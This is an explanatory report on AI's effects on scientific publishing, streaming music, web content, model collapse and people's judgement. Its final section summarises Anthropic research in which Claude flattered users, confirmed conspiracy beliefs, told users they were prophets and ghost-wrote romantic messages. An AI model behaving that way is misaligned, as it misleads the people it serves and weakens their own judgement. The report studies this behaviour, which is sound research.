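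Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis on real arXiv papers with flags that had nothing to do with AI. When they flagged abstracts containing the words "data", "paper" or "find", output appeared to rise as much as it did with the AI detector. Random flags produced a rise almost as large.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the flaw was real but did not explain the whole result. Among authors with papers flagged by the detector in 2023, output was 17% or 25% higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. The same test on earlier years found no rise. This comparison has no control group, so some of the increase may be general growth. A more cautious test found a rise of about 7%, which they consider a lower bound. They do not claim that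 AI caused any of the increase. A rise of 7% to 25% is therefore easier to defend than the originally published figure, at least for the models of 2023 and early 2024.

The dispute does not affect the finding that matters most to reviewers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. The study measured complexity by the length of sentences and words. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. On Freelancer.com, well-fitted proposals merely stopped predicting good work once language models were common, whereas in science, complex AI-assisted prose became a mildly negative sign.

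One explanation is that writing precisely about a difficult subject used to require knowing it well, whereas a language model can write impressively about anything. Reviewers may also recognise the style and dislike it, in which case acceptance partly reflects their taste. Either way, they can no longer use polished writing as a quick sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will instead rely more on famous names and universities, which would hurt outsiders.

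### Two thousand possible papers from one survey

Some papers are nearly worthless even though their data are real. The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey publishes data on the diets, blood tests and illnesses of thousands of people in a form that software can easily process. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, looked for papers that used the survey to link a single factor to a single illness. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between January and early October 2024.

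A researcher with data on, say, 100 factors and 20 illnesses can test 2,000 pairs for a link. Even if none of the factors has any effect, about 100 pairs will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and each can become a paper. A reviewer sees one competent analysis and doesn't know about the other 1,999 tests. Suchak and colleagues found that papers failed to correct for such false discoveries and often used only part of the available data without a good reason. They suspect that AI and companies selling ready-made papers are behind the increase in papers, though the count alone can't prove it.

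### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers also use AI, and detectors disagree about how much. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which introduces a detector of that name, compares it with Pangram Labs' EditLens on the reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026:

| Kind of review | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Written entirely by AI | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and improved with AI | 32% | 61% |
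| Written by a person alone | 44% | 34% |

By both detectors' estimates, AI had a part in more than half of the reviews. The estimates differ on how many reviews it wrote entirely, which matters more because a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may not have read it.

There is some evidence that Pangram's labels are accurate. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Pangram raised almost no false alarms on ICLR reviews from 2022. It also identifies 58 cases in which authors accused an ICLR 2026 reviewer of using AI, and Pangram had flagged 50 of those reviews as entirely AI-written. But authors complain only about reviews they already suspect, so these cases provide little evidence about how often Pangram raises false alarms.

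Polished reviews are harder to classify. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that about 3% of human-written reviews polished with AI were mistaken for AI-written ones. This can't explain the gap between 24% and 5%, because even if 61% of reviews were polished, the errors would add less than two percentage points. But the error rate is still too high to justify punishing people. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a third of them polished, it would lead to about 750 false accusations. *Gen-Review* (2025) reports that a different detector, Binoculars, flagged six ICLR reviews from 2019 to 2022, before chatbots were publicly available.

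The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) randomly assigned some of its 2026 papers and reviewers either to a ban on AI in peer review or to a rule that allowed limited help from it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, although reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where the conference allowed AI. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted using it in ways the rules prohibited. The experiment therefore compares two rules that many reviewers broke, and it can't show what happens when AI replaces the reviewer.

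### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are better evidence that poor output gets past reviewers. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. It found 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers.

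Research on language technology has the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference. Numbers are smaller in computing education, where invented references in the main American conference's proceedings rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

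People still need to confirm the results of automatic checks. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), the computing education study, examined 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm only 30 as fabricated.

An invented reference rarely changes a paper's result, but it shows that the authors cited something they had not read and that no reviewer looked it up. As in the courts, software can do most of the searching for cited sources, but checking whether a real source supports the claim takes much longer.

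### Limits on submissions

arXiv does not peer-review papers, but volunteer moderators check whether they are suitable. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 requests for support, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, including any that moderators reject, as 闻乐 (2026) explains for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The same article says that arXiv's AI category has grown more than sixfold in two years and that moderators see many "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several papers. The limit applies only to the person who submits, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to take turns. A team of ten could still submit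 20 papers a month. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap. The rule has been in force for only two months, which is too short a time to judge it.

Research funders face similar pressure. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has limited lead researchers to six grant applications a year, after one submitted more than 40 in a single round.

ICLR has chosen a more selective limit for 2027. Nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, and authors may submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among them. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no such reviewer. ICLR rejected a quarter of those without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by its own reviewers. The rule makes sense because authors who can't review use up reviewing time without providing any in return. But ICLR admits that many of their papers were excellent, and that newcomers may now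 offer authorship to an expert who contributes only a name.

The limit of 20 submissions per author restricts hardly anyone, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that total submissions still tripled to 60,000.

Some organisers and reviewers judge the writing itself. The NeurIPS track for opinion papers rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) in 2026, mainly because Pangram flagged too much of their text as AI-generated. The reviewers who signed the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* refuse to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated. They argue that such prose gives them less reason to believe the authors chose the claims deliberately and could defend them. They accept that prose is an imperfect clue and want conferences to find a better one.

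### Five papers and a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to check directly whether authors understand their papers. For 2027 it limits each author to five papers, publishes every submission with the authors' names, and requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI, and because submissions are public, reviewers no longer risk giving a chatbot a confidential paper. The presenter cannot be AI-generated, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

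STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. The rules have not kept submissions down to their old level, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. A limit of five papers per author also wouldn't stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one each. The videos may work better as a test of quality, and the first evidence will come when STOC announces its decisions on 1 February.

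Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, welcomes the extra effort that a video requires. But it warns that videos could disadvantage non-native English speakers, and that the limit of five could hurt students whose supervisors write a lot. The first objection is serious because AI had just made it easier for non-native speakers to compete in writing.

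Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, whose output rose by 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of this difference may come from the same statistical flaw, which inflates the results most for groups whose papers the detector flags most often. But cheap translation and editing very likely help people who write in a second language.

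AI can also improve a paper before a reviewer sees it. ICLR (2026) announced a Google tool that comments on drafts and cited a survey of ICML authors who had used it. Among respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Google staff helped write the announcement, and satisfied users may be more likely to answer a survey. Still, each gap that authors fix before review saves reviewers some work.

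### Correct proofs that nobody has understood

A rule that excluded AI-generated papers would also exclude some of the most important mathematics of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many practical problems, such as dividing a network optimally, even slightly improving on the known approximate methods is extremely hard. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

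A computer has checked the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in Lean. But the day after the proof's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the other proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI.

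Until recently, a correct proof of a difficult theorem was good evidence that its author understood the subject. STOC's organisers say that people can now solve important open problems without knowing why anyone cared about them. Such an author can't answer questions after a talk or suggest what to study next. Here too, the effort needed to produce a paper no longer screens out people who don't understand the subject, although in this case the paper may be excellent.

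Universities therefore have to find new ways to judge people. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count". Counting papers is now even less informative, and many recommendation letters also seem to be AI-written. A group of theorists proposes that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them, for example at a blackboard. This would also give candidates much less reason to produce more than three papers.

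Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go only to choosing the problem, having the decisive idea and taking responsibility for the result. The principle is consistent but hard to apply because the tools keep improving, so a proof that earned someone a job in January might count for nothing by June. Talking through mathematics with someone at a blackboard measures something that changes less as the tools improve.

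It is less obvious that science suffers when nobody understands a correct result. Mathematicians have long used theorems whose proofs they never read, and engineers use many more. But somebody could usually explain those proofs, and the explanation often led to the next discovery. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so a person still has to confirm that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. Biology and medicine have no equivalent of Lean, so a reader who can't follow a paper has to trust whoever produced it.

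In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that society will still need mathematically trained people, because people can't govern machines if they defer blindly to their output. He also thinks mathematicians should decide for themselves which questions are worth asking, now that they can no longer rely on difficulty as a guide. He answers the possible charge that this moves the goalposts by saying that a theorem's importance was always a human judgement.

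Preserving this expertise would not cost much, since Braverman estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians. He worries more about mathematicians who already talk as if they were irrelevant. If students believe them and choose other careers, mathematics will suffer the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if universities keep funding every post.

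## AI-made songs, articles and videos: how much is made and how much is used

Counting AI-made songs, articles and videos is a poor way to measure how many people hear, read or watch them. A streaming service can store a million bad songs that nobody plays, whereas an editor has to read a bad paper before rejecting it. Deezer, a French music streaming service, is unusual in publishing figures for both supply and use.

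Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, and they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (The Star, 2026) reports that the figure was 75,000 a day in April and only 10,000 little more than a year before that. These tracks account for just 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, usually because bots were playing the songs, compared with 8% of streams across Deezer's whole catalogue.

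So between 10 and 30 of every 1,000 streams are of AI tracks. If 85% of those are fake, people chose to play an AI track between 1.5 and 4.5 times. This is a rough estimate, because the 85% figure is an upper limit and comes from the previous year.

The low figure doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI music, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Some AI bands on Spotify have drawn millions of streams without listeners being told how the music was made. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the about 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups were different people, and one track among hundreds may mean very little listening, but many listeners evidently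 don't notice the AI tracks in their playlists.

An earlier survey for Deezer included a blind test with two AI songs and one human one, and 97% of people couldn't tell the difference. If that means only 3% labelled all three songs correctly, people did worse than if they had tossed a coin for each song, which would get all three right one time in eight. People probably assume that a human made a song unless something sounds wrong.

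### How Deezer recognises a machine-made song

Most music generators compose in a compressed form and then expand the result into a full recording. The expansion leaves small peaks of energy at regularly spaced frequencies, which people usually can't hear. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that the position of the peaks depends on how the generator is built, not on the music it learned from. A detector can average the sound over the length of a track, subtract the smooth background and look for the peaks that remain.

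Deezer says its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones (Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026)). At 90,000 AI tracks a day, it would miss about 180. If people upload roughly as many human tracks, it would wrongly flag up to nine of those a day. Deezer labels whole albums rather than single tracks to reduce such errors.

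These are the company's own figures and may not hold for every generator or for recordings altered to escape detection. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, have built a detector that handles one common alteration.

### Who pays for songs that nobody hears

Streaming services generally pay musicians from a shared pool, in proportion to how often their songs are streamed, as Lewis Silkin's *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit* (2024) explains. Suppose a service shares out $1 million for 100 million streams, or one cent each. A singer with a million streams gets $10,000. If a fraudster's bots add 10 million fake streams, the fraudster collects about $91,000 and the singer's payment falls to $9,091. The service still pays out $1 million, so the fraud costs it nothing directly.

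Michael Smith, from North Carolina, did this on a large scale. According to the indictment, as summarised by Fortune (2024), his accounts streamed songs about 661,000 times a day and earned $1.2 million a year, or half a cent a stream. He used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million in all (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). He pleaded guilty in March 2026 and was sentenced in October to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*).

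Smith needed AI to make many songs, because hundreds of thousands of daily plays of one unknown song would have looked suspicious. The same plays spread over 20,000 songs come to 33 a day for each song. The songs didn't have to be good, because hardly anyone was meant to hear them.

When Deezer detects fraudulent streams, it leaves them out of the royalty calculation. In July 2026 it announced that it would also delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for six months. Deezer says the effect on human artists' royalties is now minimal. Services that can't detect the fraud still pay royalties on fraudulent streams, which leaves less money for other musicians.

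### Between a tenth and a half of the web

Three studies have measured AI writing in samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their results appear to conflict because they measured different things. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers new articles. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, covers English pages of any age. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers pages of any age in all languages.

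| Study | What it measured | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% (mainly AI-written) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |

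Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, so AI can write half of all new articles and still account for a much smaller share of what is online. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025. It ran 55,400 articles through three commercial detectors, each of which flagged less than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. The 35% figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and those pages may not be typical.

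The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, especially because both teams used the same free detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for errors. They treated any flag on a page from before 2022 as a false alarm, and used texts of known origin to estimate how many AI pages the detectors missed. In those tests, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text. Correcting Bestvater and colleagues' 10% for such misses would raise it only to about 14%. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from other choices, such as how high a score counts as AI and whether to include very short pages. Until somebody reconciles the two methods, between a tenth and a third is a fair summary for English.

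AI text is less common on sites that receive more links from other important sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by these links and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Harvard and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% in the bottom group. The share was about 6% on American government and university sites and 30% on .com sites.

Not all of this text is slop. The less connected sites include a dog-walking service in Louisville. If its owner asks a chatbot to tidy up a page of correct prices, the page counts as AI-edited, but customers lose nothing. None of these studies checked whether the pages were accurate or useful.

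### What search engines pass on

Readers see much less AI text than the totals suggest. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. AI had written 14% of the articles on those pages and 7% of those in first place. The share was slightly higher, at 18%, among the web articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited when answering questions.

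Even these figures may be too high. The detector Graphite used in this study wrongly labels 4.2% of human-written articles as AI-generated, and correcting for its errors lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%. The data are also more than a year old, and Graphite measured where articles appeared, not whether anyone clicked on them.

AI video seems to reach people more easily than AI music. In 2025 the video software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 short videos it was shown. It judged 104 of them, or 21%, to be AI-made. This was a single account with no viewing history, so the result may be quite different for someone who already uses YouTube. Kapwing also looked at 15,000 of the world's most popular channels and found 278 that published only AI slop, with 63 billion views between them. YouTube counts a view as soon as a short video starts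 playing, so many of these viewers may have swiped away at once, but the total is still far above the near-zero audience for most AI songs on Deezer.

### Imitation newspapers and trust in real ones

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, keeps a list of news sites that are run by AI with little or no human oversight and don't tell readers so. It counted 49 in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. They often have bland names that could belong to a real local paper, and many depend on advertisements that software places automatically, so a company may fund a site without knowing it. The count doesn't show how many people read these sites, and it includes only those NewsGuard has found.

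Established newspapers use AI too. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local outlets. An editor may have checked those articles carefully, so they don't belong in the same category as articles from a website that runs without human oversight.

People might respond to AI fakes by believing nothing, including accurate news. The best evidence comes from an experiment by the economist Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025) with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. They showed a random group of readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. Those readers then trusted the news less, including the Süddeutsche itself. But they visited its website 2.5% more often in the following days, and slightly more of them still subscribed five months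 later.

So distrust can make a reliable source more valuable. This is encouraging for a newspaper that already has paying readers, but a new local paper without a reputation may find it much harder to show that it isn't one of the 1,271 sites NewsGuard identified.

### What happens when AI learns from AI

Language models learn largely from text on the web, so future models will learn partly from what earlier ones wrote. This could lead to what researchers call model collapse, in which successive models, each trained on the output of earlier ones, lose variety and accuracy. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different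 colours.

Human heights are a simpler case. Suppose they follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, which is a variance of 100. The first model fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people. The second fits its own curve to 100 heights drawn at random from the first model's curve instead of from real people, and each later model does the same with the one before it.

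Each fit tends to be slightly too narrow, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average, which always lies closer to the sample than the true average does. With n heights, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. For n = 100 the loss is only 1% per generation, but after 100 generations about 37% of the variance is left (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the standard deviation has fallen from 10 cm to about 6 cm. If the average is still 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm has fallen from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,000. A typical run ends up even narrower, because a few unusually wide runs raise the average variance. The rare cases disappear, which for a language model could mean unusual dialects or little-known facts.

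This example discards all the earlier data at each generation, which real developers have no reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that errors stay bounded if each model trains on the original data plus everything produced since. In the bell curve example, keeping all the earlier heights gives the second model 200 to learn from and the third 300, so each new batch matters less. The expected loss of variance at step k is then 1/(100k²), which is 1% at first, then 0.25%, then 0.11%. These losses add up to less than 2%, so about 98% of the variance remains however many generations follow.

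The performance of current models supports this reply. Since 2022, AI text has grown from almost nothing to perhaps a quarter of the web, yet in the same period models went from making up court cases to solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Their developers can keep old archives, filter new pages, and train on AI output that a program has checked, such as a proof in Lean. The best models are clearly not collapsing as those in Shumailov's experiment did.

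A loss of variety is harder to rule out, because a model can be very good at mathematics and still write in one style. Bestvater and colleagues found that words AI overuses, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled in frequency on the web since 2023. Visokay and colleagues expect later models to pick up the patterns of earlier ones in this way. But dull prose is a much smaller problem than a collapse, and developers could correct it if customers cared enough.

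### Fewer visitors for the sites that AI learned from

Keeping the original data doesn't provide facts about later events. People still have to write those down, and some of the sites where they do this for free are losing visitors.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that the site's human page views in recent months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It blamed AI answers and young people's preference for video platforms, but couldn't say how much each had contributed. Meanwhile, programs that collect data for AI had helped raise the bandwidth the Foundation needed for images and videos by 50% since January 2024. The Foundation predicts that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteer editors and donors, which is sensible because most editors start out as readers.

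Search engines now answer many questions directly. In one month of 2025, about six in ten people whose browsing Pew studied saw at least one search page with an AI summary (Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*). In a related Pew analysis, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. The summaries probably didn't cause the whole difference, because they may appear more often for simple questions that need no further reading.

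The evidence is stronger for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little use. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites. Posts made after the release got similar votes to earlier ones, so the site hadn't just lost its worst questions.

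A programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot in ten seconds is better off than one who waits a day for a stranger to reply on a public forum. But anyone with the same problem could find the stranger's answer, correct it or learn from it, while the chatbot's answer stays in a private conversation. The chatbot's company can use that conversation to improve its models if its terms allow, but rivals and volunteer projects can't. Nobody has shown that models are less accurate about new programming tools as a result, and AI companies can pay experts or have AI test code directly. Even if those methods work, the public still loses a shared record.

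### Grub Street had to sell its rubbish

Earlier media also produced rubbish, and audiences coped with it. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* gives several examples. In the early 1700s, poor writers around Grub Street in London churned out pamphlets and sensational stories, and "Grub Street" came to mean bad writing. Yet Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. By 1908 the United States had roughly 8,000 nickelodeons, cheap cinemas that needed a constant supply of films. Most of those films were forgettable, but an industry grew from them, and directors such as Martin Scorsese later learned their craft on B-movies.

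Part of this comparison holds up well. People who enjoy an AI video of a heartbroken cat are much like those who bought penny ballads. AI writes half of new articles but a far smaller share of those near the top of Google's results, so AI articles have not crowded out everything else.

A printer in 1720 lost money on the paper if nobody bought a bad pamphlet. An AI song can earn money from bots with no human listeners, and a fake news site needs only a few clicks to cover its costs. Scientific American points out that slop costs almost nothing to make but takes up other people's attention and leaves them with doubts. The old hack writers also learned their trade by writing badly for years. Someone who generates 500 songs may learn very little about music, although others use the same tools with care.

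The word "adapted" is also unclear about who did the work. Readers in Defoe's time learned which printers to trust. On Deezer, it was mainly the company's software that kept AI tracks away from listeners, most of whom couldn't have recognised them. According to *The AI Slop Problem* (2026), users who have to do the sorting themselves, as on the craft marketplace Etsy, find it tiring and may leave the site or stop caring whether something is AI-made.

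### Who controls the filters

Filtering works best where a company has a clear way to detect AI and a reason to use it. Deezer had both, and by August 2026 it had kept 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations. It also benefits from the problem because it has sold its detection technology to other companies since January 2026 (Deezer, 2026). The music magazine Billboard uses the tool to find AI tracks in its charts. One company's test can therefore affect a musician's career well beyond its own service.

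Google has more mixed motives. It ranks other people's articles but also writes summaries that reduce the need to visit them. Its video site, YouTube, earns advertising money from popular videos whether a person or a machine made them. The blog post on slop expresses doubt that large technology companies will put users ahead of profits. A filter that removes slop can also remove things its owner dislikes, and owners can likewise change a chatbot's answers, as the case of Grok shows.

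Detectors can also harm individuals. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing. Its organisers put the winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's writer denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the paper appeared.

Deezer plans to give users some control by the end of 2026, with a setting that removes AI music from their search results. In its latest survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out AI music, so a majority may not turn the setting on. Labels also make mistakes easier to challenge. A musician whose album Deezer wrongly labels as AI can see the label and complain, while a blogger whose article Google has moved to the second page of results sees only a drop in visitors.

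## What happens to people's judgement and skills when they rely on AI

Filters can keep AI output away from people who don't want it, but hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots for it. Some ask for help with a spreadsheet, and others ask whether to leave their husband. People who trust the answers more than their accuracy warrants may act on false beliefs, and over months or years they may also lose the ability to notice wrong answers.

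### Three ways a conversation can mislead

The largest study of how chatbots affect people's judgement comes from Claude's maker, Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer website. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about her situation are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values.

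Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulating her. If Claude agrees after hearing only her side, she may come to believe something false, which the researchers call reality distortion. If Claude tells her that protecting herself matters more than talking to him, and she adopts that priority even though she normally values openness, this is value judgement distortion. If Claude then writes an angry message and she sends it unchanged, this is action distortion.

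The researchers used two AI models to find such conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those where the problem hardly arises, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three scales. For example, on the reality scale, letting a wrong statistic pass is mild, and confirming a delusion or inventing information is severe. Software then grouped and summarised the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

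Severe cases were rare. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research. The last column applies each rate to 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues suggest as a cautious figure for a large chatbot.

| Kind of distortion | Severe cases | At 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
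| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

One conversation can count in more than one row. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate on one of the scales, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In some of the severe cases, Claude told users that colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, or that they were prophets. In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages over 50 or 100 exchanges, including which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending the next one. Claude mostly agreed with what users already believed and seldom made things up. Users had usually asked for its verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?"

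### How much harm the figures show

These rates mainly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescription. The doctor could easily mislead the patient but may not do so.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. That is about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's words and apparently regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" about messages they had sent. The true figures may be higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot.

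The severe rates are also less exact than they look. In tests, the AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard for rare events. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the AI had rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, these would make up more than half of the severe total. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter wrongly removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and Claude may be too lenient when rating its own conversations.

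The data come from one company's users and are a year old, and Anthropic says its newer models have tended to flatter users less. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they can't show whether a person becomes more dependent over time. Outsiders can't check the conversations, but the researchers published their prompts so that other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots.

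### Higher ratings, and a rising trend

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Anthropic keeps these rated conversations for longer than others, so the researchers could use more than 500,000 of them to follow changes between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

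New versions of Claude came out shortly before the sharp rise, but the researchers don't think this explains all of it. Users may have become more willing to discuss their private lives. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations about relationships are potentially disempowering, and another 400 contain complaints that Claude misunderstood the question. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the total falls to 800 and the share of potentially disempowering conversations rises from 5% to just over 6%, although nobody is worse off.

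Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern reversed when they had acted on Claude's moral verdict or sent messages it had written, partly because the method counted expressions of regret as a sign that a user had acted. The users who acted on a false belief are more worrying, because they kept rating their conversations highly and apparently never found out that anything was wrong.

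These ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. They often use a preference model, a program that learns to predict which of several answers people would like best. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average answer. So this model didn't reward the behaviour as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage it either.

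### From private conversations to society

Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humans could lose influence over society as institutions stop needing them. *Who's in Charge?* connects its own argument to this one through competition at work. People will have to compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with AI systems that act alone. If these teams of humans and AI work faster and more cheaply, but produce articles, laws or products that don't reflect the humans' values, they could drive out people who work without AI. More and more important work would then drift away from what anybody wants.

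The study's data give this step little support. Such competition would take place in software and business, but disempowering conversations were rare in software and uncommon in business. Having Claude write one's love letters doesn't give anyone a competitive advantage. The rate was about 5% for conversations about society and culture, some of which may involve people forming political opinions. But private delusions that differ from person to person, such as one about colleagues and another about being a prophet, don't push society in a common direction.

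Society-wide disempowerment does not require poor judgement either. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Their study is therefore evidence of a separate problem, which could make it harder for people to recognise and resist society-wide disempowerment.

### An adviser that gains control as its user stops checking

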